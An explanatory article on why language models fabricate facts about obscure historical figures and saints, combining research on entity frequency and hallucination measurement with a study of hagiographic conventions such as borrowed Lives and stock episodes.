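# Why language models fabricate about minor historical figures and saints

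## What does it mean for a model to fabricate?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state invented details as fact, such as a date of birth, the title of a dissertation, or the name of an abbot's teacher. They may be especially likely to do this with minor historical figures and saints, because often little is recorded about any one of them, while writing about people of that kind follows a strong pattern. One explanation is that the model has read too little about the person and fills in details that fit the pattern. Judging that explanation requires knowing roughly how a model learns facts and what counts as an invention.

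Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run a neural network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and reward the answers that people or other programs rate highly, until it follows instructions and replies to what the user asked.

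The model has to reconstruct anything it says about Dante from its weights, because training doesn't give it a table of facts. What it can recall this way, without searching or reading a document, is called its parametric knowledge. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) contrasts this with non-parametric knowledge, meaning passages that a search system retrieves and gives to the model. When an assistant searches the web first, a false statement may come from the page it found, so tests of factual recall usually switch search off.

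### Fabrication, hallucination and error

A fabrication is a specific claim that a model states as fact but that isn't based on any source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

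Whether a claim is fabricated doesn't depend on whether it is true. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, but the correct guess is as unfounded as the others. A model that repeats a mistake from its training text has made an error but hasn't fabricated anything. Nor does a model fabricate when it repeats the story that Saint Denis walked away carrying his own severed head. That is a traditional claim, one that an old source such as a saint's Life makes, whether or not it is historically true. Kalai and colleagues can treat falsehood and lack of grounding as interchangeable because their mathematics assumes that the training text has no errors, an assumption that can't be made about text on the lives of saints.

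To tell whether a model invented a false statement or repeated one, researchers need to see its training text, which most developers keep private. For *HALoGEN* (2025), Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues took false statements from a range of models and searched large open corpora for their origin. In some cases the corpora contained the right fact but the model still produced a wrong one, which happened often when models named the colleges that US senators had attended. In others the corpora contained the falsehood, so the model could have copied it, as with the names of software packages that do not exist. The researchers call an error a fabrication when the corpora contained neither the right fact nor the wrong one. But a senator's wrong college may also have no source, in which case it is a fabrication too, though one that better recall would have prevented.

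"Hallucination" is a more common term than "fabrication" and a much looser one. In psychology, it means perceiving things that are not there. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use it for fluent text that is inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence. They also include departures from the user's instructions, such as writing a full paragraph when the user wanted one sentence. Within factual hallucination, they distinguish contradiction, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, from fabrication, such as claiming that a Sarah Collins reached Mars in 2022. This distinction is harder to apply to an obscure abbot than to a capital city, because a wrong name for the abbot's father contradicts the record only if a record of the father exists.

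Researchers are uneasy about the word "hallucination". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

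The meaning of "confabulation" is even less settled. Clinicians use it for false accounts that fill a gap in memory without any intent to deceive. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked the same question about the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant as its target and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, reserve the word for errors that persist however the question is rephrased. They would class the sotorasib answers as a "semantic illusion", because the model can evidently produce the right answer. As far as three attempts can show, the three birthdays fit both definitions, since they vary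 at random and are all wrong.

Instead of fabricating, a model can abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Studies differ on how to classify hedged answers. Kim and colleagues put "I am not sure but maybe" followed by a wrong date in the same class as a plain "I don't know", whereas a stricter grader would mark the date as an error.

### How often an entity appears

Entity frequency is how often a person, place or thing appears in a model's training text, and it varies widely. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) searched Dolma, the 11-terabyte open corpus used to train the OLMo models, for the names of entities from a large public database. About two-thirds of the entities appear fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% more than 100,000 times. Entities that appear rarely are called long-tail entities.

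Few companies release their training text, so researchers often have to estimate how often it mentions a person. They usually rely on the number of views that the person's Wikipedia page receives. Mallen and colleagues chose page views as a sign of how much the web is likely to discuss someone, because views are easy to look up, while counting mentions in billions of words takes far more work and can be noisy. But page views measure readership, which can differ from the amount of text about someone. A news event can multiply views after the model's training has ended, and an article that nobody opens may still be copied across the web.

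Page views can separate Joan of Arc from a village hermit, but they are close to useless for ranking two hermits by how often they appear in training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions across the full 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models and compared the counts with page views. For people, the rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the 200 rarest people, it was 0.003. The 0.82 is partly a result of the sampling. The sample held only the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent out of 5,000, so a measure that separated the two groups but ordered people randomly within each would already score about 0.75.

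Other comparisons fall in between. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives some support to page views, reporting that they correlate at 0.68 with the probability that one model, Llama-2-7B, assigns to an entity's name without context.

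The other common stand-in is a count of documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to identify the entities named in 2.1 terabytes of text. For a question such as where Dante was born, they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This comes closer to what a model had the chance to learn, but a document can mention both without stating where Dante was born. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, each matched to a trivia question, 33% held enough to answer the question, another 27% held something relevant, and the remaining 40% were irrelevant.

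Simpler counts, which only search for a string of letters, do worse. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LMEnt* that a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses every sentence that calls them only "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns mentions of the city and the animal. Adding an entity's aliases to the search made the results worse overall. Saints are hard to count this way because many share a name and the spelling varies between languages.

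A name can be fairly common in the training text while a given fact about the person is almost absent. Gottesman and colleagues found that a small model's accuracy tracks the number of passages that mention the subject and answer together more closely than it tracks page views or the count for either one alone. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier found that when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either one alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

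### Hidden states and probes

Some of the evidence comes from inside the model. A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, every layer receives a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and passes the updated vector to the next layer. The vector that represents a word at a given layer is its hidden state. People can seldom interpret the individual numbers, but together they may carry information about the word, such as whether a name belongs to a person or a town.

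A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict one such property from a model's hidden states. They fit it to the hidden states for some labelled examples and test it on the rest. As a baseline, Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict from the model's final hidden state whether its answer to the question is correct. Success would show that the hidden state contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

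Probes, and other signals meant to separate two groups, are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues' probe averaged 0.687. Their own method, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.790. The probe also did worse on kinds of question that were not in its training data, so a high score on a single set of examples may not carry over to others.

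### Three meanings of "concentrates"

The claim that fabrication concentrates among obscure people could refer to three different quantities. The first is the error rate per question: of all questions about such people, how many receive a false answer. The second is how often the model asserts something false instead of abstaining, in the cases where it does not have the right answer. The third is the share of all the model's errors, on every subject, that fall on obscure people. (Most tests count false answers, whatever their origin, so "error" has to stand in for "fabrication" in all three.)

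Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) give separate formulas for the first two in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions. Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and declined answers. The error rate per question is *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). Their "hallucination rate" is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), which leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

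A model's error rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, can differ widely from its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current edition, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It is therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions, or roughly 70% of those it doesn't get right. In the 2025 edition, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was also wrong on about 22% of all questions. The questions changed between editions, so the two models can't be compared directly, but the same error rate can come from a model that recalls a lot and guesses at most of the rest, or from one that recalls little and usually declines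 to answer.

The third quantity depends on what people ask. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative figures | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 9,900 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 9,306 | 20 |
| False answers | 495 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 99 | 40 |
| Error rate per question | 5% | 40% |
| False answers as a share of all non-correct responses | 83% | 50% |
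| Share of all errors | 93% | 7% |

The model is eight times as likely to give a false answer about an obscure person as about a famous one, but obscure people account for only 7% of its errors because hardly anyone asks about them. On the middle measure, the model does better with obscure people than with famous ones because it abstains on half of the questions about them that it cannot answer.

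Real questions tend to be about famous subjects. Mallen and colleagues found that Natural Questions, a test set drawn from Google searches, consists largely of questions about popular entities, and they built PopQA to cover less popular ones. A test set like PopQA can measure the error rate per question at each level of fame, but we would need records of what users ask to know what share of a model's errors in ordinary use is about obscure people.

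Open-ended answers add another denominator, the number of claims a model makes. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 69% of GPT-5.4's claims about the least popular entities were correct, against 62% for the most popular, but it produced only 34% of the known facts about the least popular entities, against 47% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures as popularity rose. A model that makes few claims about an obscure person can get a larger share of them right, and whether that counts as more or less fabrication depends on the denominator.

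The explanation from thin training text is mainly about the error rate per question. How often a model asserts a falsehood when it could have abstained also depends heavily on post-training, and the share of all errors that involve minor figures depends on how often people ask about them. The 40% in the table is the relevant figure for someone asking about one particular hermit.

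## What is unusual about saints' lives and minor figures as training text?

Most of what a model can have read about an early medieval hermit goes back, often through several intermediate sources, to hagiography, the literature that Christians wrote in honour of their saints. The classic account of how hagiographers worked is *The Legends of the Saints* (1907) by Hippolyte Delehaye, a Belgian Jesuit and one of the Bollandists, a group of scholars who edit the sources on the saints. Delehaye defines a hagiographic text by its purpose, which is religious and meant to edify. Such a text may also be good history. Eusebius, bishop of Caesarea, wrote about the martyrs of Palestine as an eyewitness, and Delehaye ranks his account as a historical record of the first order. But most hagiographers wrote centuries after the event and knew far less.

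The historian Thomas Head describes some hagiographers' motives in Christianity Today's *Great Lessons From Bad History* (2001). Eddius Stephanus, a priest who wrote a Life of Bishop Wilfrid in the early eighth century, thought that knowing what Wilfrid had been was itself a path to virtue. The monks of Ely had a more practical interest and recorded how their long-dead patron helped them acquire and defend property.

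Church services also created a demand for Lives, because the clergy were expected to read part of one aloud on the saint's day. When the abbey of Exeter acquired the oratory of St Piran in Cornwall, it had to commemorate him. In *A modern confusion between St Piran, and the "Saint" Pir who died while drunk*, Roger Pearse, a blogger who translates early Christian texts, supposes that a canon of Exeter was ordered to produce a Life. He explains that the result is the Irish Life of St Ciaran of Saighir with the names changed. Someone did the same for the Breton saint Sezni, so three saints share one biography.

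### The stock episodes

Delehaye reduces the story of a martyr to an outline. A persecution breaks out and soldiers arrest the hero, who confesses the faith before a judge, suffers horrible tortures and dies, after which miracles occur at the tomb. An author with no information could expand each part from other legends or from what the situation suggested. The judge is a monster, and the prisoner answers him with a sermon. In the most extravagant case, persecutors torture St Clement of Ancyra for 28 years, taking him from city to city. They burn him in quicklime for two days and lay him on a white-hot iron bed, and finally kill him by cutting off his head.

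The Life of a saint who was not a martyr has three parts. The first covers what came before the birth, including the saint's country, parents and prophesied greatness. The second runs from a pious childhood to the virtues and miracles of adulthood, and the third covers the miracles after death. The details depend on the saint's profession. A bishop has to resist his own consecration, since accepting it gladly would show a lack of humility. An author can safely credit any monk with fasts and vigils. "You ask for a portrait and you receive a programme," Delehaye remarks. He quotes a description of the abbot Fursey as handsome, chaste, affable, prudent, patient and much else, and asks whether the same could not be written of every saint.

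### Borrowed Lives

Many hagiographers copied from earlier texts. The biographer of St Vincent Madelgarus took his preface from the Life of St Erminus and then added a second preface from Gregory of Tours, the sixth-century bishop and historian. The story of Vincent's marriage comes word for word from Gregory's Life of Leobardus, and the deathbed scene comes from the Life of St Ursmar. A blind cleric recovers his sight at Vincent's tomb, a miracle Gregory had told of St Martin. The biographer did have one real source, the Life of St Waldetrudis, a member of Vincent's family, and he copied six chapters of that too.

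Hagiographers sometimes copied an existing saint's life and changed little more than the name. The account of St Martina's martyrdom is identical to that of St Tatiana, and Delehaye notes that Martina appears to have been unknown in antiquity.

His most detailed case is St Procopius, because Eusebius's account survives and the later legends can be checked against it. Eusebius describes a church reader and exorcist who lived on bread and water. Brought before the judge Flavianus at Caesarea, Procopius refused to sacrifice to the gods or the emperors, quoted a line of Homer about having a single king, and was beheaded. The first later legend is seven or eight times as long and adds speeches, tortures and an executioner who drops dead. In the second, Procopius is a pagan officer named Neanias who converts after a vision on the road and kills 6,000 enemies with the help of a miraculous cross.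 Later writers gave this story to St Ephysius of Cagliari, and again to an unknown St John whose body had arrived in Venice in 1215.

Delehaye's third version of the Procopius legend, a wordier retelling of the second, survives in the most copies, while the least inaccurate of the three was the least popular. Someone who learned about Procopius from the Greek manuscripts, giving every copy equal weight, would think he was a soldier. The frequency of a claim is therefore a poor guide to its truth here, although it may be a good guide to what a model will recall.

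A detail that fits the genre pattern may still be true, and a resemblance between two Lives does not prove that one author copied the other. Delehaye mentions John Colombini, who died in 1367, and Ignatius of Loyola, who died in 1556, both of them fully historical. Both died in Italy on 31 July, turned to religion after reading the lives of the saints, and founded orders with almost the same name. Popes named Clement suppressed both orders.

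### Series, namesakes and feast days

Saints' Lives seldom circulated alone. *Stylometry for Noisy Medieval Data* (Camps, Clérice and Pinche, 2020) describes thirteenth-century French collections that group them by type, with apostles, martyrs, confessors (saints who did not die for the faith) and virgins placed separately. In 1906 the philologist Paul Meyer worked out how three of these collections grew. The first held only apostles, the second added martyrs, and the third added 22 more texts, mostly on confessors and virgins. Nearly all the Lives are anonymous, and successive editors rearranged them. In such a book, or a transcription of it used as training text, each martyr appears among other martyrs with similar stories.

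Stories about saints who share a name tend to merge. Material about Cyprian of Antioch had entered the story of Cyprian of Carthage by the fourth century. The legend of St Fronto of Périgueux contains an episode from an Egyptian legend about another Fronto, which may be why it has a caravan of seventy camels crossing a desert on the banks of the Dordogne. Saints whose names are only similar can also be confused. Pearse found the BBC and other websites repeating a legend that St Piran died by falling down a well while drunk. This story is not in the medieval Life of Piran. It comes from the Life of St Samson, which describes the death of Pir, an abbot on Caldey Island.

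One saint can also become two or more. Procopius was an exorcist, but after legend made him a soldier, some Greek calendars listed the soldier and the exorcist separately on 8 July. They honoured the exorcist again on 22 November, and some copies add a Procopius "who suffered in Persia" on the 23rd. Delehaye is confident that they are all the same man. In another calendar, a copyist created a martyr called Tripodis by misreading the place-name Tripoli. Respectable sources may therefore give different dates for a saint's feast, and some of those dates may belong to a person who never existed.

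### Entries on minor clergy, officials and scholars

Writing about minor figures of later periods follows its own pattern, which comes from reference books. An entry on a vicar or a civil servant in a biographical dictionary usually gives dates and parentage, school and university, a list of posts with their years, any publications, and finally the death and burial. Entries on saints in modern handbooks are just as regular. In *The Saints of Cornwall* (2000), the historian Nicholas Orme begins his entry on St Austell with the dated spellings of the name, then covers the medieval Life that mentions him, the evidence for his cult, the parish church and the feast. Pearse (2020), in *Who was "St Austell"*, copied out the whole entry but found its opening lines hard to decipher.

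The pattern of a saint's Life supplies the content itself, since "he healed the sick" is much the same claim whoever the saint is. A dictionary entry has a fixed set of headings, but the facts under each are particular to the person. For example, Gilbert Doble, who wrote dozens of pamphlets on Cornish saints, was vicar of Wendron for almost twenty years until his death in 1945. Pearse implies that he studied at Oxford, which would be a fair guess for an Anglican clergyman of his time, but no one could infer his college or the year of his ordination from the pattern. An honest compiler who lacks these facts leaves them out, whereas the hagiographers Delehaye describes filled the gap. Experiments would be needed to show whether language models do so more readily when the headings are familiar.

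### Three kinds of statement about a saint

Statements about a saint fall into three groups, according to the evidence for them. A historically supported statement has evidence independent of the tradition, such as a contemporary account or a dated document. A traditional but unhistorical statement appears in a Life or in local belief, without such evidence. "Unhistorical" here means unsupported, since few of these claims can be disproved. A statement attested nowhere has no source, and a model that states it as fact has fabricated it. "Legend" would be an ambiguous name for the second group because the word once covered both truth and fiction, as the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Legends of the Saints* explains.

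There is almost no historical evidence about many of Cornwall's saints. Orme (2015), in *Sand, surf, and saints*, counts 140 saints from the early culture of Brittany, Cornwall and Wales who have had churches or chapels in Cornwall. Seventy of them have been honoured at one place in Cornwall and nowhere else. Orme thinks we can truly say only that they gave their names to places some time before about 900. Even their sex may be uncertain. Keri of Egloskerry, for example, was regarded as male in the twelfth century and female by the fifteenth.

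St Austell, or Austol, is better documented than most minor saints and has a town named after him, but he has no Life of his own. He appears in the last two chapters of the Life of St Mewan, which a Breton author wrote in the tenth or eleventh century and which survives in full in only one manuscript, from the sixteenth century. Pearse (2024) translated it into English in *Vita S. Mevenni / Life of St Mewan*. Mewan is supposed to have lived in the early sixth century, but the earliest known mention of him is in a charter of 816, according to Armelle Le Huërou, who has studied the dating of the Life.

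Most of the Life is about Mewan, and it contains many of the usual episodes of a saint's life. He is nobly born in Gwent and has a blameless childhood. He crosses to Brittany with St Samson, accepts a gift of land in perpetuity (Pearse suspects that the monks had their own property rights in mind), and makes a healing spring flow where he marks the ground with his staff. On the way back from Rome he puts his stole round a dragon's neck and drags it into the Loire. Austol, a priest and Mewan's godson, enters only when Mewan is dying, and asks who will look after him now. Mewan promises that Austol will follow him in death in seven days. Austol does, and when the monks open the tomb they find that Mewan's body has left room for him.

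Here are six statements that a model might make about Austol.

| Statement | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| His name is in a tenth-century list of saints. | Historically supported | The list survives, with Mewan's name in it too |
| A church in Cornwall bore his name by about 1160. | Historically supported | A document of 1155 to about 1160 |
| He was a priest and Mewan's godson. | Traditional but unhistorical | Life of Mewan |
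| He died on 28 June, a week after Mewan. | Traditional but unhistorical | Life of Mewan |
| He came from a noble family in Gwent. | Attested nowhere | The Life has this of Mewan, not Austol |
| He dragged a dragon into the Loire. | Attested nowhere | The Life has this of Mewan, not Austol |

Both supported statements are about a name, and neither describes anything Austol did. Delehaye found the same in whole classes of legend, from which a historian can often safely keep only the saint's name, the shrine and the date of the feast. The two unattested statements could appear in almost any Life, and nothing in the one about a noble family would make a reader suspicious.

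Some claims are harder to identify as fabrications. According to Celtic Saints, a devotional website, Mewan and Austell founded the two adjoining Cornish parishes that bear their names on their way to Brittany. The Life does not mention Cornwall. In the early seventeenth century, the antiquary Nicholas Roscarrock reported a local belief that the two had been great friends and had lived in those parishes, but that is a different story and does not fit well with a monastery in Brittany. A model that generates the founding claim may be repeating the website rather than fabricating.

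### Why this makes scoring hard

A model that repeats the Life's account of Austol's death has not fabricated it, but it misleads readers if it presents the story as history. It would be accurate to write "In an eleventh-century Life, Austol dies a week after his godfather," but without the mention of the Life, the sentence states as fact something for which there is no good evidence. Delehaye made the same distinction for human readers. In a passage quoted by Omnium Sanctorum Hiberniae (2012), a blog on Irish saints, he writes "Only do not mistake it for history," while saying that he has no wish to wage war on legends.

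Removing the miracles from a saint's legend doesn't make the rest true. An eighteenth-century scholar named Lami cut the fabulous parts from the legend of St Minias and produced a plausible biography, which Delehaye considered no truer than the original. A summary of Austol as "a sixth-century Breton priest who served under Abbot Mewan" would be the same sort of biography. It contains nothing improbable, so readers have less reason to doubt it than if it included the moving corpse.

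Whether an answer about a saint counts as correct depends on what the grader compares it with. The story of Mewan's deathbed promise to Austol counts as correct if the grader uses the Life, but as unsupported if the grader uses the historical record. Neither standard is a reliable test for fabrication. Suppose a model knows nothing about either saint and guesses that both were nobly born. Judged by the Life, the model is right about Mewan and wrong about Austol, although it produced both guesses in the same way. A grader who relies on the Lives will therefore miss some fabrications, and will miss more where a Life closely follows the usual pattern.

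The Life puts Austol's feast on 28 June. Roscarrock put it on the Thursday after Whitsunday, and by the nineteenth century the parish was holding its feast on Trinity Sunday. An answer key that accepted only the June date would count the other two as errors.

To establish that no source makes a claim, a grader would have to check every source. When Pearse looked for the sources on Austell in 2020, he found the Life only through a library with restricted access, and at first he could not find Doble's pamphlet or the standard article on the tenth-century list online. A grader who searched only the open web could mark a claim as fabricated even though a Cornish clergyman had printed it in 1939.

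## Do models make more errors about rarer entities?

Most research on this question uses subjects that are easier to grade than St Austell, such as film directors, married couples and twin towns. The answer keys come from Wikipedia or Wikidata, a public database of facts. In almost every test, models answer fewer questions correctly when the subject is rarer. They don't always make more false statements, because some abstain more often.

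### Training documents and accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues gave trivia questions to two families of models with public training text, GPT-Neo and BLOOM. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Every sample question in the prompt came with an answer, so nothing encouraged the models to abstain, and most of the responses not marked correct were probably false answers rather than refusals.

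The researchers checked whether questions about rare subjects are simply harder. They took a set of questions that five people had each answered with the relevant text in front of them, and scored one person's answers against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern, which makes it unlikely that the rare questions were badly worded or ambiguous. But the models had to answer from memory, and the researchers point out that Wikipedia articles on rare subjects are shorter, which makes the answer easier for a reader to find.

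A comparison like this shows only a correlation, since obscure subjects may differ from famous ones in ways other than how much text exists about them. Kandpal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed the training text. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They then took 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). They deleted every document relevant to any of these questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained another model on the rest.

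The model retrained without the relevant documents did much worse than the original on questions that had many such documents to begin with. On questions that had only a few, both models did badly and differed little. This is good evidence that having many relevant documents in the training data causes a model to answer correctly. It is less direct evidence about obscure people, because accuracy on them is already so low that deleting documents can hardly reduce it. Showing that more text would help with an obscure hermit would require adding documents about him.

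The retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The researchers looked only at questions whose documents they had removed to account for this, but that doesn't separate the effect of the missing documents from that of shorter training. Training another model with a random 30% of the pages removed would have separated the two effects. Shorter training is still unlikely to explain a large drop if it made the model only slightly worse in general.

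The evidence in *When Not to Trust Language Models* is correlational. The 14,000 questions in PopQA cover 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, about subjects with very different numbers of page views. For the strongest of the ten models, a version of GPT-3, correct answers correlated with the logarithm of page views at about 0.4. Larger size mostly helped with popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, this model scored 19%, barely above the 16% scored by a far smaller model with 20 billion parameters.

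Popularity made no visible difference to accuracy on questions about which country something belongs to. Models answered many of these correctly, apparently because a name often indicates the country. When a kind of question has few possible answers, models also tend to give the most common one, such as red for a colour. A correct answer may therefore be a guess, and a test of accuracy does not distinguish such guesses from knowledge.

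The researchers also gave some models a paragraph of Wikipedia found by a search program. With this help, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. Small models could therefore understand many of these questions and use the answer when they saw it, but they could not recall it on their own.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model makes something up. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted wrong answers and abstentions separately. They asked models 18,171 questions and told them to answer "unsure" when they were not confident. They ranked entities by popularity, using votes or views where available and otherwise the number of recorded facts or works. They divided the ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. Because popularity is so uneven,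 more than 99.9% of films fall in the tail.

| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 39% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 30% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 38% |
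| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 41% |

GPT-4 gave half as many correct answers about tail entities as about head entities, but it also gave fewer wrong ones, because it abstained much more often. Llama 2 abstained at almost the same rate for all three groups, so it gave more wrong answers about rarer entities as its correct answers fell. Sun and colleagues suspect that post-training accounts for such differences between models.

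GPT-4 was especially cautious about academic subjects, which included individual scholars. In the tail, it answered 3.9% of these questions correctly and 3.7% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. It still made mistakes about scholars. Asked where Josef Kittler, who wrote a thesis on pattern recognition, received his doctorate, it named the University of Surrey instead of Cambridge. On films, its accuracy fell from 59.3% in the head to 10.9% in the tail, while its rate of wrong answers stayed at about 15%.

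The rarity of the attribute mattered less consistently than the rarity of the entity. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 42.9% for the more common kinds of attribute to 36.8% for the rarest, but ChatGPT's rose from 18.6% to 22.3%.

### Biographies and descriptions

A model can invent more details in a biography than in a one-word answer. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked three systems to "Tell me a bio of" each of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and checked them against English Wikipedia. Overall, Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's statements. The figure was 80% for the people who appear most often in training text and 16% for those who appear least often.

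These percentages leave out the 14% of requests that ChatGPT declined. In the biographies it did write of the most obscure people, about five statements in six had no support. Statements near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies tend to open with facts that are common in training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors then lead to later ones.

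But an unsupported statement can still be true. Wikipedia articles on obscure people tend to be short, so they are more likely to leave out something true. Perplexity AI searches the web before it answers, so it did not have to rely on memory, but its score also fell by half as people became rarer. This suggests that poor recall is not the whole explanation. Short articles may explain some of this fall and some of ChatGPT's, though Perplexity AI also sometimes copied irrelevant search results.

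For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected up to ten web pages about each entity rather than relying on Wikipedia alone. They took 7,919 entities from real conversations between users and chatbots, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. All 15 models tested produced more unsupported claims about the entities without one. This comparison is also correlational, and lacking a Wikipedia page is a rough sign of rarity. The researchers say Wikipedia is weaker on newer subjects as well as niche ones, so some of the entities may have been too recent to appear much in the models' training data.

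The test also excluded entities for which the researchers could find no usable web pages. It therefore could not have included a saint known only from an undigitised manuscript, or many of the people about whom fabrication would be hardest to detect.

People were among the harder subjects, and results for them depended heavily on the model. The web pages supported 59% of what Mistral-7B wrote about people, compared with 86% of what it wrote about computing. For GPT-4o the figures were 88% and 94%. Claude 3 Haiku did best on people, at 94%, but the score covers only the descriptions a model wrote. Haiku declined 27% of all requests, more than any other model. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a stricter score, which gives credit only for descriptions in which every claim is correct, so abstaining earns nothing. On that score GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came first.

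### The same fact from two directions

If obscure facts are also harder in other ways, comparing them with famous ones may exaggerate the effect of rarity. A study by He and colleagues avoided this problem by using facts that can be stated in either order. For example, if Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, then Raul has a sibling named Diego. Both statements express the same fact, so the fact itself can't explain any difference in how a model judges them.

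The researchers asked OLMo 2 32B, whose training text they had searched for each name, to judge such statements in one word. One set of questions concerned married couples in which one spouse's name appears at least 100,000 times in that text and the other's fewer than 1,000 times. When the question named the famous spouse first ("Is A married to B?"), the model correctly answered yes for 70.9% of couples. When it named the obscure spouse first, the model did so for 45.0%.

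The gap narrowed to nine percentage points when the rarer spouse appeared between 10,000 and 100,000 times, and there was no significant difference when both spouses were very common. Siblings and twin towns showed the same pattern, but places that share a border did not show it clearly. For borders, rarity went with lower accuracy but barely changed the effect of word order. When one place was very rare, the model recognised about 15% of borders whichever place came first, compared with about 67% when both were common.

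This design rules out the difficulty of the fact as an explanation, but the result is still correlational because the researchers did not change how often any name appeared in the training text. They conjecture that famous people are more often the grammatical subject of a sentence, so the training text more often puts them first. But all the statements in the test were true, so a model that is more likely to answer yes after a familiar name would produce the same gap even if it had learned no more about the couples. Adding false marriages to the test would have shown whether this bias caused the gap.

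People who look up a minor figure usually start with the obscure name. A model might confirm that a well-known bishop had a certain pupil but fail to confirm this when the question starts with the pupil.

### Invented medical codes

One study found almost no link between rarity and invention. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave hospital discharge summaries to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked them to label medical terms with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that assigns a number to each medical concept. When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of the codes they produced did not exist in the current US edition. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it was −0.0386. Models invented codes slightly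 more often for rarer concepts, but the tendency was too weak to make frequency useful for predicting inventions.

The correlation depends on what the researchers counted as an invention, which was only non-existent codes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told exactly which phrases to label, it gave the right code 45% of the time, a non-existent code 14% of the time, and a real code for the wrong concept 41% of the time. The correlation therefore leaves out most of the errors, even though a model that guesses a code it doesn't know may produce either kind.

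The measure of frequency matters even more, because Born and colleagues counted how often each concept came up in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training text. Doctors constantly use abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell), but they have little reason to write the SNOMED code beside them. A model could have read about MCV thousands of times and seen its code only rarely. Blood-test abbreviations were among the phrases for which the models invented the most codes.

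The correlation also appears to use the raw frequency, whereas the PopQA result uses its logarithm. When a few items are far more common than the rest, a correlation with raw frequencies can miss a relationship that would appear on a logarithmic scale.

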